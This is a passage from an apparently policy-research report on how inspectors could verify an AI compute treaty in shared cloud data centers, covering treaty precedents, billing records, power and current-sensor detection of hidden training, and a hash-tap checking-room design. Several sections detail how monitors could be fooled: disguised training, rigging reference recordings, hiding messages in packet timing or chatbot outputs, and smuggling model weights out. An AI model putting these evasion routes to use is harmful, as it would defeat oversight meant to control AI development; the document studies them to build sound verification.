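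Article 7 sets a stricter standard than the chemical convention because it protects the inspectors' ability to reach a conclusion. A host under the chemical convention only has to make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion, so it can argue that it tried and failed. Article 7 also lets a state identify in advance the places where it may want managed access. A cloud provider could do this when it registers a data center, which would leave less to argue about after an accusation. Article 7 doesn't say whose commercial information it protects, so similar wording in an AI agreement could cover tenants as well as the provider.

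The third arrangement comes from research on nuclear disarmament. A country that dismantles a warhead may want to prove that a container holds one, but a detailed radiation measurement could reveal the warhead's design. Britain and Norway began working together on this problem in 2007. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the Norwegians played the nuclear-armed country and the British played the inspectors. They used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium.

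Britain and Norway developed an information barrier, a closed box that measures an object and shows only a green or a red light. Green means that the object meets a criterion both sides have agreed on. This is close to the highest level of blinding in a chemical test, and it raises the same question of whether the machine works. The host also has to be sure that the box isn't storing the measurement, and the inspectors have to be sure that the host hasn't rigged the green light. The British and Norwegian teams therefore designed the box together and kept it simple enough for both to examine.

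An information barrier for AI work might show one light for permitted work and another for forbidden training. The two sides could first test it on jobs they both knew. But a radiation detector measures a physical property of the object in front of it, whereas a device attached to a server might receive whatever data the operator chose to send it. Inspectors could not rely on the result unless they could also confirm that the data came from the suspected job.

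### What past treaties relied on

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 paper by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University, analyzed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international body about 47% of the time, and these bodies used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties did.

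The first figure is a problem for an AI agreement that begins with the United States and China. If it followed the usual pattern, American officials would inspect Chinese data centers and Chinese officials would inspect American ones. Tenants and their governments would probably find that the most threatening arrangement. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how rivals can limit the exposure. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Looking for banned missiles at the gate was much less intrusive than touring the production line. A data center has no gate through which a finished model must pass in a recognizable form. The closest equivalent would be monitoring its network connections.

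Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring as the main method for AI, using power data, chip exports, patterns in cloud use and information that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit in response to anomalies or government requests, and make routine visits to the most important sites. Unusual computing activity would trigger a challenge automatically, to address the reluctance seen under the chemical convention, where governments have avoided formal challenges against states with a powerful patron. In a shared region, though, the power meter shows only the combined total for all tenants. An alarm sensitive enough to detect 49 servers would therefore need data about individual customers, which could make the monitoring a bigger privacy problem than the inspection.

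Their figures show what treaties contained, not which methods caught violators. They also point out that AI changes faster than chemical weapons do and that AI work is harder to classify, since the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. A limit on training operations, like the one in MIRI's draft, avoids part of the classification problem because inspectors can count operations without judging how dangerous a model is. Inspectors would still have to judge whether a medical or safety exemption was genuine. Recruiting inspectors could also be hard. By the article's estimates, nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

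### Where a server hall differs from a chemical plant

Chemical inspectors can tolerate some delay because chemicals leave lasting traces. Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish village of Birjinni in August 1988, and British scientists still found breakdown products of the nerve agent sarin in soil collected there four years later. Nuclear material is similarly hard to clean up. In 2003 the IAEA found particles of enriched uranium at an Iranian workshop even though Iran had renovated it before allowing samples. Using managed access to delay inspectors by a few days may therefore do little to help a host hide evidence.

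A chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same afterwards as one that has served web pages. The traces of computing are in logs, bills and saved files, most of which the provider or the tenant controls. Where files are encrypted, deleting a short key can make terabytes of them unreadable. An inspector who arrives after four days of negotiation may find nothing to sample, so rules that work at a chemical plant could fail in a server hall because of the delay they allow.

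The other difference is that the secrets in a server hall belong largely to the provider's customers. Under the chemical rules, the host may point out before the inspection which equipment, documents and areas it considers sensitive and unrelated to the suspicion. This assumes that the host knows what is secret, as a chemical company does when it knows which of its processes a competitor would want to copy. A cloud provider often doesn't know which of its customers' files are valuable, and may be unable to read them. The provider in the invented region would therefore have to treat all 2,488 unrelated servers as sensitive, which would be reasonable even though such a broad claim would look like obstruction at a chemical plant.

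Separate owners can also complicate legal access. According to Tucker, the US government needs a separate warrant for each owner of a site who refuses entry. A colocation building with 40 companies in locked cages might therefore require 40 warrants. A hyperscaler owns all its servers, so one warrant might be enough.

A cloud provider's interests may also differ from its tenants'. When a chemical manufacturer has covered something, the secret it might reveal to clear its name is its own, whereas a cloud provider can clear its name by revealing a tenant's secrets. It could prove that a rack has a legitimate use by showing that a hospital rents it, what the hospital pays and when its machines are busiest. The more strictly an agreement enforced the duty to answer the suspicion, the more tempted the provider would be to do this. Negotiators could specify which facts about an unrelated tenant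 a provider may use in its defense. These could include the type of chip in a server, but should not include the customer's name or pattern of use.

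## Can inspectors tell what a machine was doing without reading its data?

Cloud providers already keep records of who rented which chips, for how long and often how hard the chips worked, to bill customers and keep their machines running. These records don't show what a customer's program computed. If inspectors trusted them, they could clear many tenants without opening a server. Otherwise, they would need their own measurements. In 2026, several researchers tested whether a chip's electricity use can show that it is training a model.

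### What the provider's records show

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists what providers know about their customers, based on privacy policies, public information and conversations with companies. The table adapts that list to a suspected training job.

| Record | What it shows about the job | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details | Who is behind the account | Customers can fake much of this |
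| Bills and machine assignments | How many chips the customer had, of what type and for how long | Customers can hardly alter these, but the provider can |
| Network volume | Which servers worked together, and how much data entered or left the group | Customers can change the pattern, probably at some cost in speed |
| Chip utilization | Whether the chips were busy, and how steadily | The same, and not every provider records it |

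Bills are the best evidence for clearing unrelated tenants. Multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the rental time gives the most operations a customer could have performed. In the invented region, the average unrelated tenant rents eight servers, or 64 H100s. These would need about six months to reach 10^24 operations at the efficiency MIRI's draft assumes, and three months even at their full theoretical speed. A tenant who has had them for six weeks can't have broken the central ban alone, whatever it was doing. Inspectors can establish this from the number of servers and the rental's start date, without learning the tenant's name.

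Bills are less useful for the draft's lower limits. The same 64 chips could pass 10^22 operations, the level above which a run needs approval, in about two days. Heim and colleagues were considering much larger jobs, since the American reporting limit at the time was 10^26 operations, which they estimated would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days. Very few customers can rent that much, so a provider would have had few to check. Under MIRI's limits, most of the region's AI tenants would still need checking.

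Network and utilization records can help inspectors narrow down what a machine was doing. A large training run tends to keep its chips busy at a steady rate, and its servers exchange data with each other in regular patterns but send and receive little over the internet. A chatbot service exchanges messages with users all day, and its load rises and falls with their habits. Network records could also link two accounts whose holders claim to be unrelated.

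Software can look for these patterns, but it makes mistakes. Heim and colleagues cited a system that could tell AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. They warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting a customer to a regulator. In this region, that rate would mean wrongly reporting about 15 of the 299 unrelated tenants.

### The cloud provider as a witness

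Heim and colleagues wanted providers to use these records on the government's behalf. A customer renting a large cluster would declare what it was for, and the provider would check the declaration against its technical data. The provider might tell the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, so most customers' records would never leave the company. It could also cut off a customer that broke the rules.

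A US executive order of October 2023 had already required developers to report their largest training runs and cloud providers to report foreign customers who carried out such runs. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring providers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers.

The order lasted 15 months. A new one replaced it in January 2025, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Ansari thinks the original order showed that governments can run such a reporting system, but not that the reports would be accurate if someone tried to deceive the government. Ansari also thinks identity checks are simple enough for one provider, and that the hard part is coordinating providers, because a customer refused by one can go to another.

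An inspection agreement would therefore need its own identity rule, binding on providers in every member state. Without one, inspectors might learn very little from the name on a suspected account. The restrictions on Chinese customers that the Commerce Department was preparing in November 2026 have the same weakness, because a provider can't refuse a Chinese company that it believes is Malaysian.

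### If the provider is helping to hide the job

All this assumes that the provider is honest. Heim and colleagues saw a risk of false reporting where the provider and the AI developer are the same company or close partners, because both profit from rapid progress. Their remedies included spot checks, a register of chip sales, operating licenses and a whistleblower scheme.

Those remedies rely on a government that wants to know the truth. If the host government is behind the forbidden job, that same government issues the licenses, carries out the spot checks and decides what happens to whistleblowers. Heim and colleagues mention China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work. An American provider with large defense contracts might help its government without being legally required to. The international inspectorate would therefore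 have to run the spot checks and the chip register itself, and employees would need a safe way to contact it.

Even then, the provider's false records have to match the equipment in the building. Suppose it hides a 49-server training job by recording the servers as idle. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that an eight-chip H100 server draws about 8 kilowatts at work, before cooling. A meter owned by the inspectors would therefore show about 400 kilowatts going to servers recorded as idle. If the provider deletes the servers from its records instead, inspectors who count the chips in the hall will find 392 more than the records list. They could also compare the serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records. If the provider assigns the servers to an invented customer, it also has to invent that customer's payments and network traffic.

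Parshall separates finding every chip from checking that the known chips are doing what their operator declared. Meters are well suited to finding chips. The electricity entering a building must equal what its parts use, apart from small losses, so a hidden load appears as a gap between the main meter and the sum of the smaller ones. On the Caltech campus, two meters on either side of a transformer agreed to within about 0.02% of the load. The Canadian utility BC Hydro compared meters to find cannabis growers stealing electricity, and reduced the theft by more than 80%. Each grower used about as much electricity as a cooled 16-chip cluster.

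Parshall's calculations concern undeclared sites, and the study only suggests that similar accounting could expose hidden chips inside a declared data center. The numbers look favorable, because the 49 servers make up 1.6% of the AI servers in the invented region and good commercial meters are accurate to between 0.1% and 0.5%. The comparison uses totals for rows and halls, so it needs no information about customers.

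These checks don't catch a provider that lies only about the type of work. If it falsely says the 49 servers are running a chatbot for a real customer, the chip count and electricity use will still match its claim, and the customer's bill will exist.

### Why the electricity bill doesn't count operations

Training the model might be expected to use more electricity than running the chatbot, so the total could give it away. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing a power meter can exclude. The energy it records has three parts:

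energy = (declared operations × energy for each) + (hidden operations × energy for each) + overhead

The inspectors know the total energy used, and the calculation assumes that they have confirmed the declared operations by other means. They don't know how much energy each operation took, because this depends on the data, the numerical precision and the chip's settings. Among the operations the researchers measured on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, the most energy-intensive used about 25 times as much energy as the least. An honest operator's total could therefore fall anywhere in a wide range, and a dishonest operator could do hidden work and stay within that range, as long as the chip has time to do it.

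Even when the inspectors knew the precision of the declared work, the researchers could not rule out hidden computing equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because they measured capacity at the declared precision, and hidden work could run at a faster precision. This is a worst case in which every uncertainty favors the cheater. In a test on a chip, they hid 41%.

Inspectors could reduce the 116% to about 34% if they repeated the declared work on their own hardware and knew how fast the suspected chip had been running, but there is no trustworthy way to observe that speed yet. With several further assumptions, including one about the kind of work being hidden, the limit falls to 5.9%. All these figures are for single chips, and Kimpson and colleagues give none for a whole facility.

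Inspectors would do better to estimate the number of operations from the chip count and the hours the chips ran, and to identify the kind of work from power use. A meter can also help establish the hours, since it shows when the machines were busy even if the provider logged different times.

### Recognizing training from the current

Training repeats a cycle in which the chips process some data, calculate how the model should change and then update it. Inference involves only the first step. For the same amount of text, training needs about three times as much computation, and the update has its own electrical pattern.

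In April 2026 Ansari wrote that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, but several have appeared since. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used sensors built into Nvidia's chips that report power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities once a second. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a coil around a chip's power cables and measured the current ten million times a second. Both pairs trained software called a classifier on labeled examples of training, inference and other computing.

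Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used a coil but gave the software only examples of permitted work. The software then flagged anything that looked different.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Nine types of Nvidia chip, up to eight in a server | One H200 | One H200 |
| Recordings | About 117 chip-hours | 930 of five seconds each, plus 680 of disguised training | 23.4 hours |
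| Main result | 98.2% classified correctly | 97% classified correctly | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged |
| An alarm means | Training | Training | Work unlike what the operator declared |
| Who could fake the reading | Whoever controls the server's software | Someone able to tamper with the coil | Someone able to tamper with the coil |

The two methods have similar results (98% and 97%) but suit different inspections. A cloud provider could use the built-in sensors to monitor its tenants, because tenants don't control the system that reads the sensors. But a provider that was itself cheating could send inspectors old readings from a lawful job. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that, in this case, their result holds only with tamper-resistant hardware, which still has to be built. Inspectors who suspect the provider need their own sensor, like the coil. They also need physical access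 to the chips, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that someone would probably have to stay on site.

Both pairs also tried to disguise training. Their classifiers usually caught disguises of a kind they had already seen and did worse with new ones. In the hardest cases, detection rates were 43% to 87% for Rahman and Tajdari's classifiers and 48% to 88% for Gargiulo and Kulp's, although an extra test raised Gargiulo and Kulp's rates to at least 98%. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%.

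False alarms are a bigger problem for the other customers. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook other work for training about 3% of the time. If only 49 of the region's 3,000 servers were training a model, a single check of every server would correctly flag about 48 and wrongly flag about 90. Repeating the check would remove some of the errors, but a lawful job that looks like training once may look like it every time. Many of the other customers will also be training small models legally, so the classifier can correctly detect training where there is no violation.

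A classifier's accuracy may not carry over to a different setup. Kimpson ran Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. One caught the hidden training in three test runs but also labeled every recording of a model reading prompts as training. The other made few such mistakes but missed one of the hidden runs entirely. This wasn't a fair test, because the recording equipment and the measured features differed somewhat, but inspectors in an unfamiliar hall would face similar differences.

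### Learning what permitted work looks like

Kimpson's method avoids some of this trouble by learning from recordings of the chip that inspectors want to monitor. The recordings covered three permitted activities: idling, reading prompts and generating text. The software divided the current into five-second windows and scored each by how unusual its pattern was. A second set of recordings of permitted work determined the score at which a window counted as suspicious. The software raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows were suspicious.

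On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among permitted inference. The shortest lasted about five seconds, and the median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds. This result is stronger evidence than the 99.9% in the table, which comes from recordings that Kimpson used while developing the method. But all the episodes used the same type of concealment, and nobody adapted it to defeat the monitor.

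The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time, so the test is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on a busy service. At the same rate, monitoring the suspected tenant's 4,096 chips would produce about 465 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should trigger alarms on hundreds of chips at once, but Kimpson tested only one chip.

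The method depends heavily on the reference, meaning the recordings of permitted work. Kimpson tested this by leaving some permitted activities out of the reference. When it contained only text generation, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Inspectors would notice that at once and could add the missing recording.

A second mistake was more dangerous. Idle periods were missing from the recordings the software learned from but present in those used to set the alarm level. The software therefore scored idling as very unusual, which pushed the alarm level so high that training no longer reached it. The monitor missed all 188 training episodes, but it also raised no alarms during permitted work, so it appeared to be working properly. An honest team could make this mistake.

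An operator can deliberately cause the same lack of alarms by running some training while the inspectors record. The software then treats training as normal, or its alarm threshold ends up too high to detect it. Inspectors therefore have to control what runs during the recording. Kimpson also recommends recording on several days, because a monitor using a reference recorded over a few minutes on one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Later, inspectors should test the monitor with training they start themselves. Ordinary training may be too easy to detect, so some of the test training should closely resemble the permitted work.

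These precautions don't fit easily into a short-notice inspection. Recording over several days takes longer than the 24 hours' notice in MIRI's draft. The tenant may also have stopped the forbidden job before the coil is in place, and measurements taken afterward can't show what the chip did earlier. Inspectors would need to install the coils and make the reference recordings before any dispute. In a region that reassigns its servers every two weeks, they might need new recordings just as often.

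### From one chip to a shared hall

Nobody has reported a test of these methods in a commercial cloud hall. The invented region has 24,000 AI chips, and the coil experiments measured one chip at a time. A single sensor on a whole rack would be cheaper, but it would measure the chips' combined current, and Kimpson didn't test one coil on several chips. Even one chip can serve several tenants, in which case the coil measures all of them at once.

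The variety of work is a harder problem. Kimpson's permitted work came from one small language model, but a cloud region also hosts weather simulations, video processing, drug research and programs that nobody has described to the provider. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip did undeclared non-AI work, which was correct because an alarm means only that the work doesn't match the declaration. An inspectorate could require the suspected tenant to declare everything it runs. If it required the same of 299 others, it would learn a great deal about their business from the declarations, and any tenant that started a new kind of job would set off an alarm.

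A single meter for the whole building would replace thousands of coils. In large training runs, all the chips work hard together, then use less power while they exchange results, and this cycle repeats roughly once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for this rhythm in simulated readings (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or warm up, so they used a method from sonar that follows a changing tone through noise. From five minutes of readings, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, but the smart meters in most American commercial buildings record every 15 minutes or every hour.

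Disguising the training made it slower to detect. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale experiments on a real chip, training under the disguise that most often escaped detection over a day needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. If that also held for large models, a tenant would need nearly twice as many chips or nearly twice as much time, which would show up in the chip count or the hours.

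These simulations don't closely resemble a shared region. One training run normally used 90% of the AI power, and smaller AI jobs used the rest. The method still worked when the training run's share fell to a fifth. In the invented region, the suspected job occupies 17% of the AI servers, which is close to a fifth, but the 49-server job occupies less than 2%. The building meter would also measure power used by databases, web servers and cooling equipment, which the simulations didn't include as separate, changing loads.

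Some lawful work may produce a similar rhythm, such as a company sending thousands of documents through a model overnight. The power controls inside the chips may also produce one. Several other tenants may be training small models with permission. The meter's readings don't show which tenant a rhythm belongs to or, by themselves, how big the job is.

Meters on individual pods would suit a shared region better. A large job usually fills most of a pod, as it did in the simulations, and a pod's meter leaves out most of the building's other equipment. If inspectors had reason to trust the control plane's map, they could then use it to see which tenants were in that pod.

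### What the neighbors give away

Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because a power reading contains no text, files or program code. That is fair for the content of the work, but the readings still show when a customer's machines are busy and whether they are training a model, so a rival could learn as much from them as from the customer's bill.

Detailed measurements might reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which other researchers used physical signals, such as the magnetic field around a chip, to work out a model's design and even its weights. Others reconstructed users' text from traces of which parts of a model were active. These experiments didn't all measure power, and they don't show that an inspector's coil could do the same. But the coil studies were designed to identify types of work, not to find out what else the recordings would reveal, and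 a tenant with a valuable model would want to know that before inspectors attached a coil.

Inspectors can reduce the risk by measuring less. Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, still about 39,000 a second, and their accuracy hardly changed. The simulated building meter needs only two readings a second, far too few to follow a chip's individual steps, and each reading combines all the tenants. An agreement could set the slowest rate that lets inspectors answer their question and require them to delete the readings once they have investigated any alarm.

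## Can the evidence be checked inside the data center so that only a verdict leaves?

A current sensor can suggest that a chip is training a model, but it can't identify the model or show whether anyone approved it. That requires examining the data itself. In Cankaya's design for MIRI, a few isolated computers inside the data center examine the operator's data and output a short result, much as a nuclear information barrier turns a secret measurement into a green or red light.

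The design has a prover, which operates the hardware and claims to comply, and a verifier, which checks the claim. In a cloud region, the prover would be the cloud provider, and in the worst case its government would help it cheat. The verifier would be the inspectorate or a rival government.

### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose the suspected tenant in the invented region says its 512 servers are running a chatbot. A bank uses the chatbot to answer its customers, and one asks why a card payment failed.

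The question reaches a pod over a network cable on which the inspectors installed a network tap months earlier. The tap computes a short fingerprint, or hash, for each group of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. Changing one letter of the question would produce a completely different hash. The chatbot's answer passes the tap on its way out, as do file transfers, engineers' maintenance sessions and any other tenant's traffic on the same cable. The tap doesn't distinguish between them.

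Only the hashes go to the verifier, over an optical fiber. A simple glass splitter gives the provider an identical copy. The provider can compute the same hashes from its own data and confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. The provider also retransmits the signal on its own schedule, because a rigged tap could otherwise hide messages in the timing of its pulses.

Each hash commits the provider to the original data, because the hash would no longer match if the provider later replaced the customer's question. The provider keeps the original data and writes a manifest, a list of what it says each stretch of traffic was.

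Weeks later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random, including one that covers the question about the card payment. The provider must put the matching data into the checking room, along with everything needed to repeat the work: the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how the chips divided the job, and how many requests they processed together. Cankaya argues that a computer can use these details to reproduce the original result exactly, including its rounding errors.

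The room contains at least three sets of computers. The provider trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party supplies the last. The sets come from different manufacturers and connect to the outside only through a few controlled links. Each set checks that the data matches the hash, then reruns the chatbot to see whether the declared model gives the recorded answer. Finally, it checks what the agreement's rules cover, such as whether the work was inference or training and whether the model was on an approved list.

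Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which neither side may fully trust. A small, simple computer therefore gives the fast chip the question but withholds the recorded answer, so that a rigged chip can't copy it.

A result leaves the room only if all the computers agree, and the provider gets a copy of it. If the record passes, the result can be just the hash that the computers checked. The verifier then learns that one record passed, but not which bank was involved or what its customer asked. If the computers agree that the record breaks a rule, the result can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

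The check can also fail in three ways, which have different meanings.

| What happens | What it means |
|---|---|
| The provider can't produce the data, or the data doesn't match the hash | The provider has failed the check outright |
| The rerun gives a different answer from the recorded one | The provider described the work falsely, or there was a technical fault |
| The computers in the room disagree | No result leaves, and both sides investigate the room itself |

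A mismatched rerun is the hardest result to interpret because innocent errors can cause one. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, or an engineer can record the wrong software version. The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every such error as a violation, but the verifier can't accept every excuse either, because a cheater would then always blame a malfunction. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for ordinary faults beforehand and to agree on a series of deeper checks that ends by identifying the cause. The design doesn't specify those checks.

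### How much a random sample proves

The verifier can check a random sample of the records instead of all of them. If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n*, its chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 300 checks, it has a 95% chance of catching one if 1% of the records are false. With 3,000 checks, it has the same chance if only 0.1% are false. These numbers are the same for a small pod and a huge data center. Repeated rounds also favor the verifier, because a government cheating in secret has to escape detection in every round.

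But the share of false records can be much smaller than the share of forbidden computing, because a training run inside a pod may send out little except a finished model, while a chatbot sends out a constant stream of answers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, assume that each chip produces 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second and that each token takes up 200 bytes of network traffic. On those assumptions, the suspected tenant's 4,096 chips would send out about 140 terabytes a day, and one copy of a 200-gigabyte model would be about one part in 21,000 of a month's traffic. If the provider had disguised that copy as chatbot answers, the verifier would need roughly 64,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding part of it. An automated system might manage that many checks, but a team working by hand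 couldn't.

The verifier can also account for the chips' time. If the confirmed chatbot work would have kept all the chips busy, they had no time left to train anything. This works less well when the declared service is lightly used. If the chatbot used only 40% of the chips' capacity, the remaining capacity could perform 10^24 operations in about five days at the efficiency that MIRI's draft assumes. Cankaya suggests an additional test in which the verifier asks for randomly chosen contents of a machine's memory and times the reply, which would take longer if the machine had to fetch the data from somewhere else. Nobody has yet shown that such a test can tell one server's memory from its neighbor's over a network.

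Declared training is harder to check than a chatbot because most of a training job's traffic stays on the fast connections between its chips, where a tap on the pod's outside cable can't record it. Cankaya proposes either drawing the monitored boundary around the whole cluster that trains the model or tapping the internal connections as well. The internal connections carry so much data that the taps would probably have to sample it, and engineers are still testing whether they can split the light in such fast cables without disrupting them. In the invented region, a boundary large enough for the suspected job might include other tenants' pods.

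### When a neighbor's data is in the sample

The verifier never receives unrelated tenants' data, but a random challenge can send that data into the checking room. If the whole region had taps and its traffic were spread evenly over the servers, about 83% of challenges would select traffic from someone other than the suspected tenant.

Limiting the draw to the suspect's traffic doesn't entirely solve this, because the tap computes each hash over a group of packets that may belong to different customers. A single hash might cover the bank customer's question and part of a hospital's file. To reproduce that hash, the provider would have to put both into the checking room. Taps on cables that serve only the suspect's servers would avoid the problem. They would cost more than one tap for a whole pod, but most large AI jobs occupy whole servers, so those tenants' traffic already runs on separate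 cables.

Where tenants share a cable, the provider could label each stretch of traffic in the manifest with a customer code, so that the verifier can skip other customers' traffic. A cheating provider could label forbidden work as another customer's, such as a hospital's, so the verifier would need to sample the skipped stretches occasionally. The room could run a narrower test on these samples, checking only whether the data came from a server outside the suspect's allocation, and then erase the data without examining its content.

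Encryption is another problem, because a cloud provider often can't read its tenants' traffic. The fingerprinting paper mainly concerns an AI company that answers its own customers, so the prover can decrypt the traffic or store the keys for later. A cloud provider often can't do either, because its tenants hold the keys. It could reproduce a tenant's hash by supplying the encrypted data, but the computers in the room couldn't read that data. This protects a hospital whose traffic is sampled by accident, but it also protects a suspect tenant, so the agreement would have to make tenants with large AI clusters save their keys. Web software normally discards such keys when a connection ends, so tenants would have to change their systems to keep them.

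The provider must also store the traffic for as long as the verifier may ask about it, unless it can recreate the data exactly. This storage is probably the largest new risk for the other tenants. A hospital that deletes a patient's record would want the provider's copy of the transmission deleted too, and a thief would find a year of everyone's traffic more valuable than anything in the checking room. The agreement could set a short storage period for tenants not under suspicion and a longer one for the suspect once an inspection begins. The verifier could not check anything the provider had deleted before then.

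### A budget for faults

The checking room can leak even if it sends out only agreed results, because the verifier's computers inside it read customers' data. Suppose someone has secretly programmed one of them to give a wrong result whenever a certain company's name appears in a record. When the name appears, the computers' results don't match, so no result leaves, and the verifier learns from the missing result that the name was there.

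A deliberate fault of this kind reveals one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. The prover and verifier therefore need to agree on how many faults they will tolerate before they suspect sabotage. Which checks failed can reveal somewhat more than the number of failures alone. If an agreement allowed ten faults in 1,000 checks, the pattern of failures could carry at most about 78 bits. That is roughly the size of five of the 100 billion numbers in a large model, which is too little to steal the model but could be enough to confirm that a particular person was a clinic's patient.

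Cankaya sets a stricter standard for the room than for the servers outside, because even a few bits leaking to the verifier could matter. A provider that smuggled a few bits past the taps would gain little, since the results of most forbidden work are far bigger. The room might need only three racks, which guards can watch more closely than a whole data center. The electricity supply is a weak point because power lines can carry hidden signals. Nobody has settled how to power the room safely, or how each side should install its machines without the other tampering with them.

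### Why even encrypted data stays on site

Cankaya prefers to check records in a room at each data center, so that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. A cheaper option, which Cankaya also mentions, would be to build one well-guarded checking center and send it encrypted records from many data centers.

A government that can't read an encrypted copy today can store it until someone finds a way to break the encryption. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. The agency issued the warning on December 2, 2026, after AI companies had told the government about new weaknesses in cryptography.

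Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. However, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that separate research by Anthropic had weakened the mathematics behind two of those standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though without a practical way to break either.

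This shows how quickly confidence in an encryption method can change, though not that a rival could read a hospital's encrypted files now. Medical records can remain sensitive for decades, and if the inspectorate had received encrypted copies in 2025, no later upgrade by the provider could have protected those copies.

Hashes are much safer to send abroad. In the fingerprinting paper, a hash is 32 bytes long however long the record is, so the verifier couldn't recover a long record from it even if the cryptography failed completely. Short, predictable records are an exception. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and look up the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could work out a plausible sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens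 in each message or having each hash cover about 100 network frames, the containers that carry packets.

Larger groups of packets make guessing harder, but on a shared cable they also mix more tenants' data into each hash. This is another reason to put taps on the cables of individual servers, where a group can be large and still belong to one customer.

### What it would cost, and what nobody has built

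Storage is cheap. For a data center with 100,000 chips of the H100's generation, all running chatbots, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the prover would have to store about 1,260 petabytes (1.26 million terabytes) a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data center's cost. At the same rate, the invented region's 24,000 chips would require about 300 petabytes a year and €5.4 million in drives. The estimate assumes a very wasteful data format, so a chatbot company could store far less. It doesn't cover tenants who move large video or scientific files, and a region full of them could need more.

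The devices also look affordable. A reprogrammable chip costing around $4,000 could hash 400 gigabits of traffic a second, and stock exchanges already use similar equipment to record trades. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. This is a target rather than a measured price, and it has to cover the guards, the checking rooms and the work of connecting cables in a hall where customers expect no interruptions.

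The harder engineering problem is stopping a dishonest provider from sending out the results of forbidden work in ways the hashes don't capture. The provider could hide messages in the packets' spare fields, or in the order and timing of the packets. The proposed gateway overwrites the spare fields with random numbers and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. Each side contributes to the random numbers and commits to its contribution before seeing the other's, so neither can use the numbers to send a message.

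Hidden messages in the chatbot's answers are harder to remove. Because of small rounding differences between chips, a model can give slightly different answers to the same question, and a dishonest provider could choose among them to encode information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token can still leak when the verifier's rerun tolerates these differences. At that rate, 200,000 busy chips could send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days, and the suspected tenant's 4,096 chips would need about 23 days to send out a 200-gigabyte model. Exact reruns would remove most of this leak, but they require the provider to keep the detailed records that the checking room needs anyway.

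The system also assumes that data has no other route out of the monitored machines. A hidden radio or a signal on the power line would bypass the taps. Cankaya recommends filters and jamming devices to keep such leaks below a few thousand bits a second, since stopping them completely may be impossible.

No one has yet tested the full system in hardware. The researchers simulated part of the gateway at 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. Other teams have built several of the components at full speed, so the gap may be an engineering problem. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes two early projects, neither of them in a commercial hall with hundreds of tenants. Amodo is building a pilot that combines taps and reruns on one rack of Nvidia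 H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs racks of H100 servers that a government-funded team tries to fool, with a promise to publish the failures too.

### How a neighbor could clear itself

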